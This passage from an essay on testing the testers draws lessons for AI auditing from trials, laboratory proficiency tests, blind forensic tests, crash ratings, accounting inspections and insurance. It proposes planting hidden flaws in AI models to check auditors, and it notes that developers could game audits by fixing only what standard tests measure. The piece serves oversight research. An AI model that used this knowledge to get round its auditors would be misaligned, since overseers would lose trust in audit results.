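Proxies explain little of the drop, because success also became much rarer in trials that counted illness or death. Registration doesn't seem to explain all of it either. Among trials whose primary outcome was death from any cause, three of the five earlier ones found a benefit, compared with none of the four later ones. Researchers have less discretion when counting deaths, so the earlier treatments may have been better. Perhaps researchers had already found most of the treatments with large benefits by the time of the later trials.

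Registration probably had a real effect, but we can't tell how large it was, because the trials in the data went from all unregistered to all registered around 2000, when other things may also have changed. Positive results are uncommon in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 mega-trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

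AI auditors could copy trial registration with little effort by publishing their tests and failure criteria before seeing the model. METR disclosed how much its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended on the choice of analysis, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have reported whichever number the client preferred.

### Practices that failed when someone tested them

Researchers have also tested treatments that doctors already used. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. According to HospiMedica's *Reversal of Established Medical Practice Common*, 363 of the articles tested standard care. In 40.2% of these, the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, and in 38% the results supported it.

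*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) was larger and found a lower rate. Of the 3,017 trials it examined, about 1,640 tested an established practice, and it counted 396 reversals among those, or 24%. We can't infer from either figure what share of all medicine is useless, because researchers often test practices they already doubt and editors like surprising results. Some of the reversals are also less certain than others, since later reviews of all the evidence confirmed 53% of them and were inconclusive for 28%, and nobody had reviewed the rest.

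Medicines made up a third of the reversals, even though they need approval. One reason is that doctors also prescribe drugs to patients unlike those in the original trials. Two common antidepressants, sertraline and mirtazapine, did no better than a placebo for depressed people with Alzheimer's disease, although guidelines recommended mirtazapine for depression at any age.

Reversals can be very valuable. By the 1990s, hormone therapy after menopause was one of the most widely prescribed treatments in the US. A large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, then found that a common hormone combination increased heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that estimated the trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent.

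Sellers rarely pay for this research. Industry alone funded 9% of the reversal studies, and 64% received no industry money. A company that already sells a treatment has little to gain from testing it again and a lot to lose. AI audit firms will have the same incentive to avoid testing their methods once those methods become standard, so someone else will probably have to pay for the tests.

### Knee surgery after the sham trials

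An operation doesn't need the FDA's approval, even if the instruments do. In arthroscopic knee surgery, a surgeon inserts a camera and small tools through small incisions, often to trim a torn meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint. Supporters point out that patients have less pain afterwards. To find out whether the surgery causes the improvement, researchers compare it with a sham operation, in which the surgeon cuts the skin but leaves the cartilage alone.

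KFF Health News' *For Knee Pain, Experts Say Don’t Think About Scoping It* describes a trial of this kind from 2002, in which surgery was no better than a sham for older veterans with arthritis. Surgeons continued to recommend it for patients with a torn meniscus, so Finnish researchers tested it on 146 people whose meniscus had torn through wear and whose X-rays did not yet show established arthritis. The surgery again gave no meaningful benefit.

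HealthDay's *Partial Meniscectomy for Degenerative Tear Shows No Benefit at 10 Years* (2026) reports that after ten years, all three main measures of pain and function slightly favoured the sham group. Arthritis had progressed in 81% of the surgery group and 70% of the sham group. A knee replacement or similar major operation had followed in 12% of the surgery group and 4% of the sham group, but this is a difference of about eight patients to three and could be due to chance. Teppo Järvinen, one of the researchers, told KFF Health News for *Knee Pain?* that patients who have the procedure do worse, which is a stronger claim than a trial of this size can support.

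The British knee surgeons' association, BASK (2026), correctly replied that the trial provides no evidence about younger people with sports injuries, knees that truly lock, or operations that repair the meniscus instead of trimming it. BASK agrees that surgery should not be the first treatment for a worn meniscus, but still allows trimming for some patients with a loose flap of cartilage if physiotherapy hasn't helped. It says separate evidence supports this.

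Countries have responded to the evidence at different speeds. The figures below come from *Evaluation of the changes in incidence and patient age of knee arthroscopy* (Ponkilainen, Uimonen and colleagues, 2023), *Arthroscopic meniscal surgery in Norway from 2010 to 2020* and KFF Health News.

| Patients and operations | Period | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland, trimming a worn meniscus | 2006–2018 | Down 77% |
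| Norway, trimming any torn meniscus | 2010–2020 | Down 72% |
| US, commercial insurance, all meniscus surgery | 2010–2020 | Down about 4% a year |
| US, traditional Medicare, arthroscopic knee surgery | 2014–2024 | Down 46%, to 91,000 a year |

The American Medicare figure probably overstates the change because it leaves out the growing number of older people in private Medicare plans. Rongen, van Tienen and colleagues (2017) found in *Meniscus surgery is still widely performed* that surgeons in the Netherlands still often operated on worn menisci in 2014.

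Finland's decline came in two steps, one a few years after the 2002 trial and a steeper one after the Finnish trial in 2013. Ponkilainen and colleagues think the second trial had more effect because it was local, got more press coverage and led insurers to stop paying for the operation. Some surgeons may have responded by recording worn cartilage as an injury, since insurers still paid for operations for injuries. But those operations fell as well, so relabelling can't account for most of the drop.

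American surgeons still have reasons to operate. Medicare allows an average of $2,159 to $3,875 for the procedure, depending on where it is done, and commercial insurers pay more than twice as much. Specialists also write the guidelines, and a joint statement by European and American orthopaedic societies endorsed the operation, though it recommended trying physical therapy first. Robert Brophy, a surgeon and researcher in St. Louis, argues that many patients benefit. Some may, but nobody seems to have a reliable way to identify them beforehand.

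In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot that reviews certain procedures before paying for them, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot includes knee arthroscopy for arthritis, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *CMS trials prior authorization for select Medicare services*, and it began 24 years after the first sham trial of that operation.

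The FDA can act faster when a drug fails. In 2008 it approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer under a programme that accepts early evidence. Later trials found that the drug, which cost $88,000 a year per patient, did not help people live longer, and the FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011. No regulator could withdraw approval for knee surgery because none had approved it. AI audits and hospital accreditation are in the same position as surgery, so the pressure to drop weak audit methods may have to come from the insurers and large customers that accept audit reports.

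### What efficacy rules cost

Critics say efficacy rules delay good drugs and stop companies from developing others. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Delay was a problem by 1980. The US government's audit office, GAO (1980), found that approval would take 15 months or longer even if the FDA met its targets for speeding up, compared with the 60-day wait before 1962. It blamed drug companies as well as the FDA for the delays.

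A fall in the number of new drugs doesn't show how many of the lost drugs would have worked. About a third of the drugs in the FDA's backward review had no proven use by 1984, so the number of new drugs could have fallen by about a third without patients losing anything that worked. But the rule requiring proof may also have deterred useful drugs, especially for rare diseases, where a company might never earn back the cost of a trial.

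Longer reviews did not catch every serious risk either. GAO's *FDA Drug Review* (1990) found that 51.5% of the 198 drugs approved from 1976 to 1985 had serious risks that emerged only after approval. The FDA still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for all but six of these drugs. Critics could conclude that the delay added little safety, while supporters could argue that the trials were too small.

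In 1992, Congress responded to complaints about delay by charging drug companies fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In 1997 it also lowered the standard of evidence. The law that created the trial registry let the FDA approve a drug after one clinical trial instead of two, and endorsed the use of proxies in approving drugs for life-threatening diseases. Lurie and Wolfe, two doctors who criticised these changes, pointed out that a record three drugs had left the market over safety problems in a single year, but that is too few to show that faster approval was to blame.

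Whether a trial is worth the wait depends on how likely the treatment is to work and how long people would take to discover a failure without a trial. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 40% chance of killing 500 people a year. A trial would take two years, and without it nobody would learn the truth for ten. On average, waiting for the trial would lose 0.6 × 1,000 × 2 = 1,200 lives and save 0.4 × 500 × 10 = 2,000. If doctors would notice the harm after five years anyway, the trial would save only 1,000 lives and wouldn't be worth the delay.

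The heart drugs and hormone therapy suggest that doctors can miss serious harm for a long time. Regulators have good reason to demand early proof that AI audits work, because failures of these audits may be even harder to notice and planted-flaw tests are quick. Regulators could still let auditors work during testing, as long as permission to use an unproven method expires on a fixed date. Auditors would then have no reason to drag out the process as some drug makers did.

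## How other industries test their testers

Congress tightened the rules for American medical laboratories in 1988, partly because of errors in the smear tests used to find cervical cancer. Laboratories must now analyse samples whose correct values they don't know, and they can lose the right to run a test if they get too many wrong. Other industries check their testers with undercover tests, public ratings, inspections of auditors' files, or insurers who have to pay when something fails. These methods have worked best where someone eventually learns the right answer.

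### Laboratories that analyse samples with hidden answers

Proficiency tests for laboratories work much like planted-flaw tests. An approved outside body sends the laboratory five samples three times a year for each procedure on an official list. The laboratory must analyse them as it would patients' samples, and the outside body marks the results. A laboratory usually passes with four acceptable results out of five, but some transfusion tests require all five.

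*Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024), a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains the penalties. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, may at first need only training and technical help. If it keeps failing, it may have to stop running that test until it passes two consecutive rounds, and Medicare may stop paying it for six months. Under the rules in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, a laboratory that skips a round or reports late usually scores zero, so it can't hide a bad result by withholding it.

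Five samples are not many, though. A laboratory that gets each sample right with probability p passes a round with probability p<sup>5</sup> + 5p<sup>4</sup>(1 − p).

| Share of samples it gets right | Chance of passing a round | Chance of failing at least two of three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 74% | 17% |
| 60% | 34% | 74% |

A laboratory that gets one sample in five wrong will therefore usually pass the year's testing. The scheme is much better at catching terrible laboratories than mediocre ones.

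Laboratories' scores on proficiency tests have improved. Edson (2005), in *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States*, reported that 35% of laboratories failed on positive urine cultures in 1994 and 7.3% in 2004. For cholesterol, failures fell from nearly 19% to 3.2%. Edson runs a company that sells these tests, and its clients were mostly doctors' offices, clinics and small hospitals. GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006) found that hospital laboratories may not have improved in the years up to 2003.

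It is harder to say whether patients got more accurate results. Peterson, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, found no study that clearly showed fewer errors on patients' samples. Scores could have risen because laboratories became familiar with the format, or because the worst laboratories stopped performing the tests they kept failing. But the review describes a study in which half of the investigations into repeated failures found and fixed a technical problem, and those fixes would presumably help patients too.

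### How laboratories game the test

Laboratory staff can usually tell which samples are tests, because test samples come in different containers and may have special labels. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how some laboratories may then analyse a test sample several times and report the average, or recalibrate their instruments before starting. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent test samples to 50 laboratories, some openly and some disguised as ordinary work. The laboratories were less accurate on the disguised samples.

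A laboratory can also send its test sample to a better laboratory and copy the answer. The law punishes this more severely than an honest failure. The laboratory can lose its certificate, and its owner can lose the right to run any laboratory for two years. *Laboratory Sanctions for Proficiency Testing Sample Referral and Result Communication* counted 78 laboratories that received one of the main penalties for sending samples away or sharing results from 1993 to 2006, out of about 46,000 that took the tests. The low count could mean that few laboratories cheated or that few of those that cheated were caught.

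Honest staff could also break the rule by following their normal routine. Many laboratories routinely send certain patients' samples elsewhere for a second test, but doing the same with a test sample is illegal. The Dark Report (2012), a trade newsletter, complained that a large hospital laboratory was losing its licence over this. The laboratory would get a new owner and director but keep its staff, its instruments and most of its methods. Congress changed the law later that year, and G2 Intelligence's *CMS Divides PT Sanctions Into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban* describes the more graduated penalties that followed. AI auditors could swap answers just as easily, so it would be better to give each a different flaw to find.

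Other problems with laboratory tests would also affect AI. Many test samples are treated human serum with the relevant substance added. In one study that Peterson and colleagues describe, this material behaved differently from untreated serum in tests for three of five tumour markers. Planting a flaw in an AI model can similarly damage the rest of the model. CMS's official list of tests has also been slow to change. Peterson and colleagues called the test for the enzyme LDH obsolete in 2008, but it was still on the list in 2024.

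*Blind testing in firearms* notes that researchers have criticised ordinary proficiency tests in forensics for being too easy and too obviously tests. The forensic laboratory in Houston therefore tests its staff by mixing invented cases into their normal workload, in fields that include firearms, fingerprints and drugs. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how the laboratory studied the way evidence arrives in each department so that the invented cases would look real.

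A regulator could test AI auditors this way by having a developer give them a model with a planted flaw as if it were the real one. The developer's staff who deal with the auditors shouldn't know about the flaw, or they might hint at it.

### Undercover tests at airports

Airport screeners also face blind tests. Government testers pose as passengers and try to carry fake weapons or explosives through checkpoints. In June 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, and ordered new training for screeners nationwide. In 2017, news outlets reported that screeners had failed around 80% of the tests in a new round.

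The public knows these figures only from leaks, because the government classifies the detailed results. That is reasonable, since a description of what got through would help an attacker. But passengers can't tell from two leaked numbers whether screening improved, especially if the rounds of testing differed in difficulty.

The failures also didn't always lead to repairs. The US government's audit office reported in 2019 that the TSA's own covert testers had submitted nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, and that the agency had formally resolved none by September 2018. Planted-flaw tests of AI auditors would need someone with the authority to act on a bad score. The scores should be safe to publish as long as the flaws stay secret.

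### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

Car buyers get much better information. The US government has published crash-test results for new cars since 1979 and turned them into star ratings in the 1990s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, began publishing its own ratings in 1995. The government and the IIHS normally buy the cars they test.

Manufacturers responded quickly to new tests, but sometimes too narrowly. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars, all luxury or near-luxury models, performed acceptably. Manufacturers then strengthened their designs. In 2016 the IIHS took seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating in this test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating there. Some manufacturers had evidently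 reinforced the tested side and left the other weaker. The IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and designs improved there too.

An AI developer could do the same by fixing only what an auditor's standard tests measure. A similar remedy is to keep some tests unannounced and change them regularly. Ratings also need updating when most products score well. By the late 2000s, nearly every new car earned four or five stars from the government, so the ratings were of little use to buyers until the government toughened them for 2011 models.

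Crash ratings predict deaths. In 1994 a government study examined real head-on collisions between cars that had done well in government crash tests and cars that had done badly. Drivers of the better cars were about 20% to 25% less likely to die. The IIHS has found that drivers of cars with a good rating in its original frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor rating. Careful drivers may choose safer cars, which could explain part of that difference. The head-on collision study better accounts for this because both drivers were in the same crash.

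Researchers were able to check the crash-test ratings because the tests imitate common accidents and tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. They could similarly check ratings of AI systems for frequent failures, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code, but they would have no data on catastrophes to compare the ratings with.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

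The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit supervised by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB sets standards for auditors of listed companies and can fine them or bar them from auditing such companies. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

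PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, review the files and question the auditors. They record a serious deficiency when the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The share of inspected audits with such a deficiency rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest US firms, the share was 20% in 2024.

These high rates are hard to interpret. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better than the ones they inspect. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong. An auditor who never counted the stock in a warehouse has done a bad audit even if all the stock was there. And a complete audit file doesn't prove that the auditor would have noticed a clever fraud.

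The best evidence that the inspections improve audits comes from outside the US. The PCAOB also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in America, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in for years. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in those countries with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is still better evidence than a fall in the deficiency rate, which auditors can achieve by keeping tidier files.

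Inspections can also help good firms win business. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) estimated that foreign auditors gained about 4% to 6% in market share after a PCAOB inspection, presumably because clients thought investors would trust them more.

Accountants have cheated on inspections much as laboratories have on proficiency tests. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then improved the files for those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

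The way an overseer checks inspectors also affects what it finds. GAO looked at how CMS checked the inspectors of medical laboratories. CMS staff often joined the inspectors on their visits, and these joint reviews rarely found problems the inspectors had missed. CMS found more when it visited separately, probably because the inspectors were more careful when CMS was watching.

### An overseer for AI auditors

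Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could pay private-sector salaries, but a government would have final approval of its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and withdraw accreditation or impose fines when the work was bad. To make industry capture less likely, they propose varied funding sources and a board with many members from outside AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint and remove board members so no single country would control the organization.

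In the most useful part of their proposal, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with the same access could repeat an audit, and that overseers should measure how often auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion. This would reveal more than reading the first auditor's file. But two auditors can agree because both used the same weak test, so the overseer should also plant flaws and check whether auditors find them.

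AI auditing is also a much smaller field than accounting, so an overseer may hesitate to ban one of only three or four firms able to audit a frontier developer. Accounting regulators have worried about this since Arthur Andersen's collapse left just four very large firms. Setting up the body would also take time because it needs new laws. Until then, Brundage and colleagues would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on public reports about audit quality published at least quarterly.

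### Why Britain started with people

DSIT, the British government's technology department, considered how to raise the quality of AI assurance in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but admitted that the quality of what they sold was unclear. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report that found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

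DSIT considered three ways to improve quality and had doubts about all of them:

| Option | What would get approval | DSIT's main doubts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills | It needs training courses that are still scarce, and a regulated profession may be premature |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | It is slow and expensive, and could imply that experts agree on methods when they don't |
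| Accreditation | An assurance firm's competence | There are few standards to assess firms against, and their services vary a lot |

It chose to start with people and postpone the other two until the market matures. On process certification, it cited a scheme for cybersecurity products that typically takes six months to a year and is so expensive that many firms opt out. An AI audit method could be out of date by the time it was certified.

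By June 2026 a consortium had begun work on the plan, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, a professional body for computing, leads the work on certifying people. It had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are involved in research on measurement. DSIT has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

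DSIT is right that certifying an unproven method could entrench it. Certifying people carries the same risk, because a course for auditors has to teach some method, and nobody knows yet which ones work. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the right degrees and certificates and still invented readings. A proficiency test would suit such a young market better. Someone plants a flaw in a model and checks whether the auditor finds it, which doesn't require experts to agree on how to audit. The measurement researchers in the consortium could develop this test while BCS works on the courses.

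### Insurers who inspected boilers

An insurer has a direct reason to care whether an inspection works, because it pays for the damage when the inspection fails. In the nineteenth century, steam boilers in factories and ships often exploded. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company started business in 1866, the year after an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. Its engineers examined boilers before and after it insured them, and an owner who ignored their advice could lose the policy.

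This suited boilers well because they often showed wear before they failed, so an inspector could prevent an explosion by spotting a corroded plate. They also failed often enough for the company to learn which defects were dangerous, and a single explosion was rarely large enough to ruin an insurer. Explosions later fell, but it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurers, because boilers also improved and governments introduced compulsory rules. Four decades of insurance had not solved the problem. A boiler explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, and the state passed its boiler law two years later.

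Cyber insurance has done less to improve safety. For years most insurers asked clients to fill in a questionnaire about their security and did little to check the answers. In 2021 researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that the industry had not lived up to hopes that it would improve its clients' security. After heavy losses from ransomware, insurers raised their prices and began to insist on measures such as a second login step for staff, but they still could not always be sure that clients complied. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy, alleging that a client had falsely claimed to use this protection throughout its business, and the client agreed to give up the policy.

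Cyber insurers have a harder job than boiler insurers did. Attackers change their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. One attack can also hit thousands of clients at once. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused roughly $10 billion in damage worldwide, and insurers spent years in court over whether their policies covered it. AI has both problems. For example, a flaw in one popular model could affect every business that uses it.

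### Whether insurers and reputation could discipline AI auditors

Supporters of AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, hope to repeat the success with boilers. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which created the certificate, also arranges insurance for the agents that earn it. An insurer that charges less for certified agents and pays for the damage they cause will lose money if those agents are no safer than others, while an ordinary auditor keeps its fee either way. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports a similar argument from Miles Brundage. Insurers could require an audit before covering companies that rely on AI, and investors or large customers could require one before signing a contract. According to techUK, insurers already consider assurance when deciding what to cover.

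Supporters of independent verification organizations, the private bodies that California's SB 813 will allow, rely more on reputation and competition. They expect verifiers to compete to find better methods, while the government withdraws approval from those that do poor work. This system could adapt to new technology faster than a fixed set of rules. But as in the market for credit ratings, mistakes hurt a verifier's reputation only if people find out about them.

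People with a stake in these ideas have also helped shape the case for audits. AIUC and Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations, both fund Brundage's institute, and people from both worked on the paper by Brundage and colleagues. The paper nevertheless predicts that insurers will be most useful for everyday risks from the use of AI, and much less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

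An insurer can learn quickly from common losses. If 2% of customer-service agents each year give a refund they shouldn't have, a few thousand policies will show whether certified agents do better. Disasters provide far less information. If n company-years pass without one, the highest yearly rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this record satisfies

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

If six frontier developers operate for five years without a disaster, they provide 30 company-years of data, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on each company's annual risk at about 9.5%. That record is consistent with a true risk of one in a million or nearly one in ten. An insurer could not use it to work out a fair price, let alone tell whether audited companies were safer.

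Policies also have a maximum payout, which weakens the insurer's reason to pay for prevention. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion, but the developer's policy pays at most $500 million. A better audit would cost $5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would save society as a whole an average of $250 million a year, but only $2.5 million of that would go to the insurer, which is less than the audit costs. The developer is legally responsible for damage above the limit, but it might go bankrupt long before it had paid for it all.

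Making auditors liable for what they miss has a similar drawback. An audit firm has far less money than a developer, and Brundage and colleagues worry that the threat of ruinous lawsuits would make auditors refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need checking. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as this doesn't leave victims with nobody to sue.

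Nuclear power offers a partial answer to the shortage of data. Reactor accidents are also rare and potentially enormous, but nuclear insurers still send engineers to inspect plants, and they judge the plants by things they can observe, such as maintenance and small mishaps. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's insurance, American law also makes every other reactor owner contribute, up to a limit. If frontier developers had to share losses this way, each would have a financial reason to want its rivals to hire good auditors.
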